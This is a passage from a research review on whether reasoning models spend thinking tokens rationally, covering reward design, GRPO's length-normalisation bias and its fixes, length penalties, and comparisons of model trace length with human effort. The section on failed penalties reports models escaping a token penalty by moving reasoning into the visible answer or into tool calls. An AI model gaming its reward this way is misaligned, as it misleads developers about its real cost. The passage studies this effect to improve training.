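The reward differs from the one in the derivation in two ways. First, it uses the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, so a rise from 1% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, whereas a user who pays for correct answers would value the second rise ten times as much. Second, De Sabbata and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 to bring the two parts of the reward to a similar scale, not to match anyone's price for computation. Taken literally, this is a very high penalty per token. Raising the probability of the right answer from 10%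 to 90% adds 2.2 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for only 22 tokens, and the trained models' traces average about 150. Many traces must therefore have negative value, in which case the theory implies that the model should answer at once. The training procedure can still keep such a trace if the other three are worse.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared them with models trained using STaR, a similar procedure that selects traces by correctness alone. The smaller model wrote 23% fewer tokens than its STaR counterpart, and the larger one wrote 32% fewer. Both were also slightly more accurate (50.1% against 47.4% for the smaller model, and 63.5% against 61.9% for the larger), though the margins of error overlap.

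Fewer tokens could mean better judgement or just a terser style, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the model could answer without a reasoning trace from those it couldn't. On the smaller model, traces for the easy questions were 50% shorter than for the hard ones with the new reward, and 34% shorter with STaR. On the larger model, they were 36.0% shorter with the new reward and 35.9% shorter with STaR, so the new reward made that model briefer but no more selective. Oh and Gobet (2025) cite the work in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* as evidence that resource-rational principles can operate in modern language models, but on this measure only the smaller model's results support that claim.

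Results were also mixed on a general-knowledge test not used in training. Both models wrote about a third fewer tokens than with STaR, though the reduction was smaller in subjects that need several steps, such as physics. However, the larger model's accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 40.2% with STaR.

### Choosing a mode before thinking

A simpler approach makes the model decide how much to think once, at the start. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each response with one of three words, NoThink, Short or Long. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 for NoThink and 1.2 for Short, and shrinks with every token. A correct Long answer earns 1.0 whatever its length. Among correct answers, NoThink therefore earns the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long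 beyond that. During training, a NoThink answer that exceeds 1,024 tokens counts as wrong, and so does a Short one that exceeds 3,000.

The caps are there because an earlier version without them failed. Training tends to settle on a single mode, since a mode with a slight advantage gets more practice, which increases its advantage. Kassenaar and colleagues first tried two modes on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In every configuration the model settled on one mode within 50 training steps, and the size of the bonus for Short determined which. Even when it settled on Short, its responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, as many as in Long, so the mode label had no effect on its behaviour. The model had nothing to gain from choosing between modes, and a single brief mode would have been optimal, because correct solutions to these puzzles take about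 300 tokens and longer thinking doesn't solve the puzzles the model gets wrong.

For mathematics, Kassenaar and colleagues added the caps, made the model use every mode during the first 45 training steps, and adjusted the training signal whenever one mode became too common. The model then kept using all three modes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the mean response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The model was never given the problems' official difficulty ratings, yet it used NoThink mostly on the easiest problems and Long mostly on the hardest.

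The model also saved tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where its mean response length fell by 76%, from 1,930 tokens to 459, but its accuracy fell from 0.831 to 0.781. On harder competition problems it shortened its responses by only 13%, with little change in accuracy. These changes are all in the right direction, but the number of tokens saved for each percentage point of accuracy lost is not consistent. It was about 1,400 on MATH-500 and about 290 on GSM8K, so a user to whom one point is worth 1,000 tokens would gain from the training on MATH-500 and lose on GSM8K. Training put no penalty on length within the Long mode, and Long responses grew towards the maximum length.

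### Deciding again at every step

An agent on a long task can't decide at the start how much to reason at each step, because the decisive clue may arrive many steps later. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that chooses a short or long reasoning limit before each action. In several of its tests, the short limit is 128 tokens and the long one is 1,024. The whole task is limited to 8,192 reasoning tokens and twenty rounds, so the agent can use the full long limit at most eight times.

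To measure the effect of a long thinking allowance, Yan and colleagues save the complete state of a task partway through and run it to the end twice, once with the long allowance at that step and once with the shorter one. Both runs follow the same rules after that step. The difference in final quality, q, and in total processing, g, shows the effect of the extra thinking, including any later repairs it prevented. Callaway and colleagues define the value of computation similarly, also counting what happens after the computation. A long look at the shop's log would get credit for a correct patch ten steps later. However, Callaway and colleagues assume the best possible continuation, whereas these runs continue with the controller's current habits. Better habits change the labels, so Yan and colleagues repeat the collection for one of their benchmarks.

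Running both versions is possible only in training. In use, the controller predicts the two differences from the visible history and chooses the long allowance if

q̂ + 0.05ĝ − p₁O − p₂H ≥ 0

Here q̂ is the predicted gain in quality, and ĝ is the predicted saving in processing as a share of the run that uses more. O measures how much of the remaining budget the longer allowance would take, and H measures how far short it would leave later steps. The controller learns the weights p₁ and p₂. O and H are both zero at the last step, when saved tokens have no further use, as a shadow price would be. The formula accounts for the user's bill only through the factor of 0.05, so halving the processing counts as much as a 2.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of success.

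With its trained controller, the agent solved 93 of 126 programming problems. It solved 92 when it always thought long, which took twice as many tokens, and 86 when it always thought short. On a memory test with 155 questions, it answered 81.3% correctly with the controller, 74.8% when it always thought long and 71.0% when it always thought short. With a different type of memory, always thinking long scored higher than using the controller, 83.9% to 81.3%. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the training labels among the programming problems, the agent solved only 83, so the original pairing of labels with problems did contain useful information. The evidence that looking ahead to the end of the task matters is weaker. With the second type of memory, they retrained the controller on labels from whole runs and scored 78.7%, then on labels from the current step alone and scored 77.4%, a difference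 of two questions.

The evidence is thin in other ways. Each run in a pair happened only once, and the controllers for some tasks learned from two dozen pairs or fewer. Every type of task needed its own controller, and the differences between policies were smaller with other language models. Training also left the language model's parameters unchanged. It adjusted only the controller, which has fewer than 5,000 parameters and which a company could add to its harness. If the harness is part of the program, adding the controller brings the agent closer to bounded optimality as defined. This also means a model without such a controller falls short of what the same hardware could do.

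### From small models to effort settings

The language models that themselves learned when to think had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and answered questions with checkable answers. Only Yan and colleagues' controller worked on tasks with tools, and none of the rewards used a real customer's price. These experiments support a limited version of the training premise, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to vary its effort in roughly the right direction on tasks like those it trained on. Larger models may well learn this more easily, since Kassenaar and colleagues blame part of their difficulty on the small model's strong habit of reasoning at length. But a larger model also has more habits that training would have to change, and these experiments don't test one.

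Effort settings are the clearest public sign that large developers train for something similar, but not every setting reflects how much a model has learned to think. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as Max but speeds up the work with four subagents.

Researchers have published several methods for giving one model multiple modes. Kassenaar and colleagues describe two that begin before reinforcement learning. ARM first trains a model on answers in four formats, from a direct answer to a long trace. Thinkless trains a model to imitate two teachers, one that reasons and one that answers directly, and ties each style to its own control token. The guides from Anthropic and OpenAI describe the settings customers control but not what training rewarded, and DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 doesn't explain such settings either.

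The developer can follow the derivation by putting the effort level in the prompt and training with a different token penalty λ for each level, so that a single model learns the best policy for each penalty. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to write less at lower effort levels, whatever the task. These methods would produce different behaviour. The next table uses the tasks of difficulty d again, with the penalty doubled from 0.001 to 0.002 points per token.

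| Difficulty d | Best tokens at the lower price | Best tokens at the higher price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 1,609 | 30% |
| 3,000 | 3,612 | 1,532 | 58% |
| 5,000 | 3,466 | 0 | 100% |

If a model has learned to weigh the benefit of more thinking against the computation it uses, then at lower effort it would cut its thinking most on the hardest tasks and abandon some of them. A model that has learned a terser style would cut about the same percentage on every task. Anthropic says that Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems at low effort, though less than at high effort, which is compatible with both explanations. Comparing token counts for the same tasks at two effort levels, sorted by difficulty, would help to tell them apart.

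## How reward artifacts, length biases and habits distort deliberation

A developer can give token use the right weight in the reward and still train a model that wastes tokens, because the procedure that updates the model from rewards can add its own incentives. The best-documented case comes from a single division step in a popular training method. Other distortions come from models trained to judge quality, token limits, and the examples that models imitate. The usual remedy, a penalty on length, can make a model think too little.

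### How a division by length favours long mistakes

DeepSeek used GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer i a reward Rᵢ. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how well each answer did compared with the rest of the group:

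Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. GRPO averages this adjustment over the tokens in each answer, then over the group. If answer i has Lᵢ tokens, each token therefore has the weight Aᵢ/Lᵢ.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO should not divide by the answer's length, Lᵢ. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. To raise the average reward, training should multiply the advantage by the gradient of that whole sum, which gives every token the weight Aᵢ. Dividing by Lᵢ has the same effect as shrinking the advantage of long answers. For example, if two wrong answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, GRPO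 gives each token a weight of −1/1,000 in the first and −1/4,000 in the second, so it penalizes the longer answer a quarter as much per token. Among correct answers, the division favours shorter ones.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on how often the model succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that high accuracy pushes a model towards shorter answers and low accuracy towards longer ones. If a model learns this separately for easy and hard problems, its effort will rise with difficulty, as the directional forecast predicts, even though training never measured whether the extra thinking helped. Problems the model cannot solve would distinguish this bias from bounded optimality, because a bounded-optimal agent abandons them early, whereas the bias would produce its longest answers there.

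Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of each answer's length, and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with both methods. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but once the reward was rising more slowly, they kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on five test sets were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Some, but not all, of the growth that researchers had interpreted as emerging self-reflection was therefore an artifact.

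Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, though the published formula for this older method doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

The effect can be small. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model's answers to 100 grade-school problems early in GRPO training and later. Wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. The bias can also shorten output. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in a picture. Its shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage at the start of training, so dividing by length pushed it towards listing too few objects.

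Correcting the bias has little effect on accuracy. In *VL Norm* (2025), which covered two kinds of task and two model sizes, Dr. GRPO's normalization averaged 66.2%, against 68.0% for GRPO's. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), Dr. GRPO scored 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points higher in two short runs, gains about as large as the difference between the runs. A developer who looks only at accuracy could easily miss the bias.

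### Who uses the correction

Many open recipes now avoid the division. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe training that weights every token equally and omits the standard deviation, and the Mellum2 report calls these changes standard in recent open systems. Both follow a 2025 recipe called DAPO in dividing by the total number of tokens across many answers rather than by a constant. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses the constant, as does the vision model above.

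Other recipes from 2026 keep the original form, which divides by each answer's own length. They include *ReSkill* (2026), which trains agents, and *GroundAnything* (2026), which trains a vision model. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) does so deliberately, to keep long answers from outweighing short ones. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends this division as the cure for length bias, but according to Liu and colleagues' derivation it is the cause. A long answer should have more total influence on training because it contains more of the choices that training has to adjust. Twenty months after the correction appeared, it is common but not universal, and these open recipes don't show what the companies behind the leading closed models do.

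### When the price of tokens cancels out

The other division in GRPO, by the standard deviation, can remove the developer's price for tokens altogether. *APR* (2026) identifies the problem in groups where every answer is correct. If the reward is 1 − λLᵢ, the answers differ only in length, and the advantage becomes

Aᵢ = −λ(Lᵢ − mean length) / (λ × standard deviation of length)

When every answer in a group is correct, λ scales both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. Correct answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens have advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 whether tokens cost $40 or $0.04 per million. Setting λ to the user's price therefore doesn't affect how strongly training favors brevity in such a group.

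The same algebra applies when every answer is wrong, provided the penalty covers wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers per group. About 66% of groups will then contain no correct answer, and in those groups training will favour the shortest wrong answer at full strength, however small λ is. The model can therefore learn to give up on problems it should keep attempting.

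APR's remedy is to leave out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Dropping the standard deviation also preserves λ but can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The model never produced the correct format when trained without the standard deviation, whereas it did so 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO.

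### Judges that prefer length

No program can check whether a report or a conversational reply is right. Developers instead train a second network, called a reward model, on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a model trained against it can raise its score by adding text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relied on reward models before reasoning models existed. Liu and colleagues note that reasoning models typically train on rule-based checkers instead, which removes the concern that a model will drift towards answers the reward model scores inaccurately. That concern still applies wherever a reward model does the scoring.

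A related bias affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward for an answer adds up how much more likely the trained model makes each token than the original model did. *Limite 1B* (2026) explains that the gap between two answers' rewards can therefore reflect their lengths as well as their quality. For example, if every token contributes 0.01, a 400-token answer scores 4 and a 200-token answer scores 2. The report's remedy is to average over tokens, which makes the two scores equal.

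Dividing by length causes length bias in GRPO but is the proposed remedy for it in DPO. This is because an outside checker sets the score in GRPO and the division distorts it, whereas in DPO the score itself grows with the number of tokens. The remedy is disputed, however. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) notes that researchers have argued since 2024 that DPO favours long answers, but reports that adding length normalization to its own method significantly lowered results on two tests of conversation and instruction-following. One explanation it offers is that a model trained this way maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the total.

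### What token limits teach

A hard limit on tokens affects only answers long enough to reach it. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026), the limit was about 16,000 tokens, and fewer than 10% of answers exceeded it when training began. The rest could have been much longer or shorter without any direct effect on their reward.

Response length depends heavily on how training treats answers that exceed the length limit. Scoring them as wrong discourages length near the limit. Some developers instead leave them out of training, reasoning that an unfinished answer may have been on the right track. In the VL Norm experiments, the model trained this way wrote the longest responses of any version, probably because exceeding the limit was no longer penalized. DAPO offers a softer penalty that begins shortly before the limit, according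 to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a more selective rule in one of its training runs. An answer that scores no better than its group's average starts to lose reward after 32,768 tokens, with the penalty reaching its maximum of 0.25 at 49,152. A successful answer of the same length loses nothing if it beats the average. This discourages very long failures, but it doesn't favor a failure of 300 tokens over one of 30,000.

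Developers can also make several problems share a single limit, as Zhao and colleagues did with their three-problem exams. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) derives the incentive this creates. Suppose a concise model finishes all five problems in a batch while a wordy one finishes only three. If they do equally well on the first three and the concise model has a 60% chance of solving each of the other two, its average reward is higher by 2 × 0.6/5 = 0.24. The shared limit's implicit penalty on length falls to zero when all the problems fit easily, and nothing ensures that it otherwise matches the penalty the user would choose.

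*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows how a developer can combine a token penalty with an effort setting. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek applied a penalty per reasoning token that shrank exponentially as the effort level rose. This is a public example of training with a different λ for each level, which R1's recipe lacked. Under a simplified model, the preferred length then increases by the same amount with each equal step in effort. The formula also caps the total deduction, so once a trace reaches the cap, further tokens add no penalty and the formula no longer discourages overlong reasoning from continuing.

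### Copied habits and the missed stopping point

A model can learn to overthink from examples of overlong reasoning, even if its training never rewards length. Developers often train a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's reasoning word by word. This teaches the smaller model to write "wait, let me check that" wherever the stronger model did, whether or not the check changed the answer. The habit can also come from ordinary text. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 base model, before any reinforcement learning, responded to one mathematics problem with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again". They also found that R1-Zero, which was trained from that model, reflected on its work more often, but that answers containing such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

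Starting reinforcement learning without example traces might avoid some copied habits. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on a trillion-parameter model trained that way. On AIME problems that this model and four others all solved, it averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half of what the others used. The models differ in many ways besides their training examples, so this is only indirect evidence about copied habits.

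In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues at ByteDance and Beihang University measured how often models keep writing after reaching the answer. They gave three models of up to 8 billion parameters the MATH-500 problems and noted the step at which the correct answer first appeared. In over half of the correct responses, it appeared before the last step. One model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. The more capable models did no better on this measure than the weakest.

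Continuing after reaching the right answer can be reasonable, because the model has to decide whether to check before it knows that the answer is right. At 40 dollars per million tokens, those 452 tokens cost 1.8 cents. On a bug worth 10 dollars to fix, a check of that length pays for itself if it raises the chance of a correct patch by 0.18 percentage points.

There is also evidence that a model's token probabilities reflect when it has finished reasoning. Ordinary sampling builds one trace, drawing each token from the model's probabilities for the next one. Huang and colleagues instead developed several traces in parallel and kept those with the highest average log-probability over the whole trace. With four traces and a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 100 problems rose from 84% to 92%, while the average response shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. In traces selected this way, the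 marker that ends the thinking tended to rank first among the possible continuations as soon as it appeared. When the team selected traces by their latest token alone, the marker ranked lower, responses became even shorter, and accuracy fell to 79%.

The model's probabilities therefore contain information about when a line of reasoning is complete, and ordinary sampling often fails to use it. The claim that models "know" when to stop goes further than this evidence, because a search over four traces also finds better reasoning, which may be easier to conclude. The reported lengths also exclude the traces that the search discarded, so the saving in total computation is smaller than those lengths suggest, if there is any.

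Training can achieve this saving in practice. Huang and colleagues' method, SAGE, searches in the same way but adds a whole reasoning step at a time. They used it to generate two of the eight training answers for each question and sampled the other six normally. After GRPO training on this mixture, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.0% on MATH-500 with 2,141 tokens per response, compared with 91.6% and 3,871 tokens before training. GRPO with only normally sampled answers also shortened this wordy model's responses, despite GRPO's length bias, but only to 3,219 tokens, with a score of 92.0%. A model can thus lose a wasteful habit without a length penalty if its training includes shorter attempts that succeed.

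Shortening a model's responses sometimes lowers its accuracy. The SAGE paper's figures show an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 falling from 67.3% to 66.0% when SAGE shortened its responses. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that SAGE halved those responses, to 9,183 tokens, but it says that accuracy did not fall.

### How penalties on length fail

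Giving up on a problem is a failure only when training penalizes tokens more than the user would, or when normalization obscures the penalty. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a simple length penalty encourages very short wrong answers. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), length penalties made training collapse, while a fixed limit shared among problems shortened answers without a collapse. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the penalty weight λ during training to keep the average length near a chosen budget, so the developer doesn't have to guess λ but must still choose the budget.

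A common fix rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each correct answer a bonus that grows from zero for the longest in its group to a maximum for the shortest. All wrong answers receive the same penalty, whatever their length. The model therefore gets no reward for failing quickly, but it also gets none for abandoning a hopeless problem after 500 tokens instead of 15,000. ALP, another method that Nohara and colleagues tested, reduces the length penalty on problems the model seldom solves. With eight answers per group, the penalty per token on a problem it never solves is one eighth of the penalty on a problem it always solves. A user pays the same per token for both, but ALP encourages long attempts where they are least likely to succeed.

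Penalties can also remove checks that were worth making. LC-R1 trains models to compress their reasoning. On MATH-500, it shortened the responses of Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 3,871 tokens to 2,076, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.3%. If each correct answer were worth 10 dollars, the shorter responses would save 7 cents per problem at the usual token price, but the lower accuracy would cost 43 cents. Training with SAGE gave responses of nearly the same length with 93.0% accuracy, so LC-R1 lost accuracy because of which tokens it removed.

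A moderate length penalty sometimes improves accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three small models with penalties of different strengths, and accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the best version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens for the version without a penalty. As answers got longer, the most common answer across repeated attempts kept improving, but individual attempts varied more. The best length therefore depends on whether the harness takes one answer or a majority vote.

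Finally, a model can shift its work to places the penalty doesn't count. DeepSeek's penalty applies to reasoning tokens, so a model could escape it by working through the problem in the visible answer. Something similar happened in Huang and colleagues' search even without a penalty. Thinking fell from 3,126 tokens to 2,213, but the text after it grew from 293 to 396, which offset about a ninth of the reduction. Agents can also substitute tool calls for reasoning. Wen and colleagues' reward counts the main model's reasoning and answer tokens, but not the computation used by a separate 4-billion-parameter controller that decides during the run whether the main model should continue, hurry or stop.

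### Repairable accidents or flawed measures?

Most of these faults have a specific cause and a known fix. Changing one line removes the division by length, a different formula restores the penalty on tokens, and the penalty can be extended to cover the visible answer and the tool calls. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models already contain some of the information they need to stop sensibly. If these faults are incidental to current training methods, waste should shrink as the methods improve, and the faults' presence in today's models is only weak evidence against the forecast for later ones. But a known fix still has to reach the people who need it. Five programming libraries contained the same mistake, and at least one current guide recommends it. Fixes can also conflict, as when dropping the standard deviation restores the token penalty but ruins the format of tool calls.

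A more pessimistic view is that training signals must rely on what a computer can measure, and a computer can't measure good thinking. For example, an agent that reads a second log while fixing the double charge might discover that the shop also issues some refunds twice. If no test covers refunds, training penalizes the extra reading and doesn't reward the discovery. Adding a refund test would fix only that case. Rare dangers are even harder to cover. In the earlier example, a safety check prevents a loss of 1,000 in one task out of 10,000. If training uses 5,000 tasks, there is a 61% chance that the danger never occurs in any of them. The check would then seem useless, and training may remove it even when the loss it prevents justifies the computation.

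This argument is weaker than it seems, because the compute-penalized objective doesn't require anyone to measure good thinking. It requires only the value of results and the computation used to reach them, and training can discover which thoughts help. Both quantities are close to measurable for competition mathematics and for code with thorough tests, so the accidents are the main obstacle there and the forecast is most likely to hold. For advice or a written report, a learned judge has to estimate the value of the result. If that judge scores answers higher for being longer, even a perfectly executed training run will produce a model that writes too much.

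## Evidence from single problems

In the simplest test of the forecast, researchers give a model one problem at a time and check whether it spends more tokens when they help and stops when they don't. Nobody can observe the right number of tokens directly, so researchers compare the length of the model's trace with how long people take or with the least computation the problem requires, or they check how accurate the model is at other lengths. Most of the results fit the directional forecast. The as-if forecast also requires models to spend roughly the right number of tokens, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

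### Problems that take people longer

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' reasoning traces with the time people took on the same problems. The published version covers seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The team timed the volunteers to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends on its hardware. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. The ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most time and tokens.

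*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across types. The higher figure is based on only seven averages. The 0.57 correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between problems of one type, which is still a lot for a model whose published training recipe does not penalize token use.

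Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar match on problems that ask for the best explanation of some observations. The logical form of such a problem doesn't indicate its difficulty, so the match is harder to produce by a shortcut. The match improved in all three models when the decoding method let them explore several lines of reasoning.

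These results support the directional forecast but provide almost no evidence about the amount of thinking. If R1 wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem, the correlations would be the same. People are also an uncertain standard, because in the perceptual judgements that Bogacz and colleagues analysed, they collected more evidence than was optimal. A model that matched them there would be overthinking too.

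### Changing strategy as a puzzle grows

A model can also save computation by changing its method. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* with a puzzle about hidden causes. The model sees a set of variables, each 0 or 1, and the outcomes of several trials. Two of the variables determine the outcome through a known logical rule, such as "the outcome is 1 only if both are 1", and the model has to find those two.

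Hu and colleagues describe two ways to solve the puzzle. In permutation, the model checks each pair in turn against the trials, so it has to keep track of only one pair at a time. In elimination, it takes each trial in turn and crosses out every pair that conflicts with that trial, so it has to keep track of all the surviving pairs.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 puzzles with ten logical rules and between 3 and 16 variables, which gives between 3 and 120 possible pairs. They ran DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next. One model in each family was a reasoning model. Another language model classified the strategy in each response, and its classifications matched human labels in 86 of 100 test cases. With three variables, the models mostly used permutation. As the number of variables grew, they shifted towards elimination and their responses grew longer.

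The experiment includes no reward for saving computation, and Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality is "an emergent property of inference-time scaling itself". But the models may be responding to difficulty without weighing tokens against accuracy. A model might switch to elimination because permutation leads to more mistakes on large puzzles, or because people in its training text switch methods in the same way. V3 also switched, although it is not a reasoning model. To show that the models weigh tokens against accuracy, an experimenter would have to keep the puzzle the same and change the penalty for each token or the value of a correct answer.

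Puzzle size also predicts the choice of strategy only loosely. Hu and colleagues' best formula uses the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, and has a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means it predicts no better than one fixed probability for every puzzle and 1 means perfect prediction. The number of pairs alone achieves 0.147. This low fit is poor support for a precise balancing of computation against its benefits, but it doesn't show that the rest of the variation is random. Errors in the classifications lower the fit, and so does leaving out the logical rule, which clearly affected the models' choices.

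The models' behaviour under the exclusive-or rule shows how easily a resource-rational explanation can fit. Under this rule, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1. The DeepSeek models used elimination less often under exclusive-or and its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all. Hu and colleagues argue that this is sensible because a single trial under exclusive-or does not rule out pairs quickly.

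A calculation makes that doubtful. Suppose that 8 of 16 variables are 1 in some trial and that all 120 pairs are equally likely to be the answer. The table shows how many pairs remain possible after the trial.

| Rule | Pairs left if the outcome is 1 | Pairs left if the outcome is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variables must be 1 | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| Exactly one must be 1 | 64 | 56 | 60 |

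The average trial rules out more pairs under exclusive-or. Elimination may still be harder there, because the 28 pairs that survive in the first row are simply all the pairs among eight variables, whereas the survivors under exclusive-or are awkward to list. But this explanation depends on the effort of keeping the list, which Hu and colleagues assume rather than measure, and Russell warned about this freedom to choose assumptions.

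### Long attempts that fail

Comparing average times across problems can hide a difference in when people and models give up. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the data released by de Varda and colleagues together with the original human data. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, because hard problems take longer and are failed more often, which could by itself make failed attempts longer on average.

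The main test used 400 ARC-type visual puzzles. Successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones on the same puzzle, but for models, failed attempts were about 26% longer than successful ones. In a joint analysis, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 log units, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50).

The difference appeared in every model with a reasonably large sample:

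| Model | Scored attempts | Failures | Difference from people (log units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 400 | 380 | −0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 389 | 322 | −0.81 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 388 | 356 | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 298 | 237 | −0.58 |

The same directions appeared on short problems in physical and social intuition, where the difference was −0.41, although the human pattern on its own was too weak to rule out chance. On relational reasoning problems, however, where the solver judges how items are ordered, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. In a joint analysis of the 58 problems they shared, failures were again longer for the models, with a difference of −0.97. The relational reasoning result deserves little weight, because its direction changes with the method of comparison and each model made only five to eight errors on the task.

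A good stopping rule can make failures longer than successes, so long failures alone don't show that models waste tokens on problems that people would sensibly abandon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cannot solve half the problems of some kind, and that on the other half each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a solution, which the model recognizes at once. A solution is worth 10 points and each token subtracts 0.001. The longer the model searches without success, the more likely the problem is to be impossible for it. The model should stop when the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen to 10%, after about 2,200 tokens. Every failure is then about 2,200 tokens long, while successes average about 725.

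The human pattern could likewise reflect too little effort. The visual puzzles required editing a grid, and among failed attempts, the median number of edits was 16 in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Many volunteers may have quit puzzles they could have solved, which may have been the right choice for those with better uses for their time. Wang therefore treats the results as a difference in how people and models allocate further work, without ranking one above the other.

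The text of the traces suggests waste a little more strongly. Among traces of similar length, failed attempts at the visual puzzles contained 0.43 more hesitation markers, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters than successful ones. Failed attempts at relational reasoning contained more repeated phrases. But a stuck model might produce such text whether or not continuing was a good bet when it began.

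The data have other limits. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the pooled result for models compares different models on the same puzzle and can't show how one model behaves when it succeeds and when it fails. The release doesn't identify individual volunteers either. The models in the table are also old and failed between 80% and 95% of the visual puzzles, whereas Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a similar benchmark, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Repeating the study with current models would require harder puzzles.

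### Whether the extra tokens help

Vankov and colleagues (2026) objected to de Varda and colleagues' comparison in a letter that Hu and Wang summarize. They found that changing the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b barely affected accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They argue that trace length may reflect learned templates for wordy output rather than computation adjusted to the problem.

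De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with the main sources of difficulty in a problem. A long trace for 2 + 2 might only mean that models have a high minimum length, above which traces get longer as problems get harder. This defends the correlation, but a high minimum still counts against the forecast because users pay for the unneeded computation on every trivial question.

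Hu and Wang tested both claims on two sizes of gpt-oss at three effort levels. The models wrote longer traces for harder arithmetic problems, such as those with more digits or a third number to add, in 47 of 48 comparisons. For people, having to carry a digit clearly makes a sum harder when it is written in numerals, but less clearly when it is written in words. The larger model's traces showed the same asymmetry, which a fixed template for wordiness would not produce.

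The effort setting, however, barely affected how long the traces were. On arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low. The correlation with human times across tasks was about 0.89 at every level. Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how a model allocates its tokens, and that the setting only limits the total. But by the criterion in their methods section, a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the traces. Vankov and colleagues' result has the same weakness, because there was hardly any extra thinking that could have affected accuracy.

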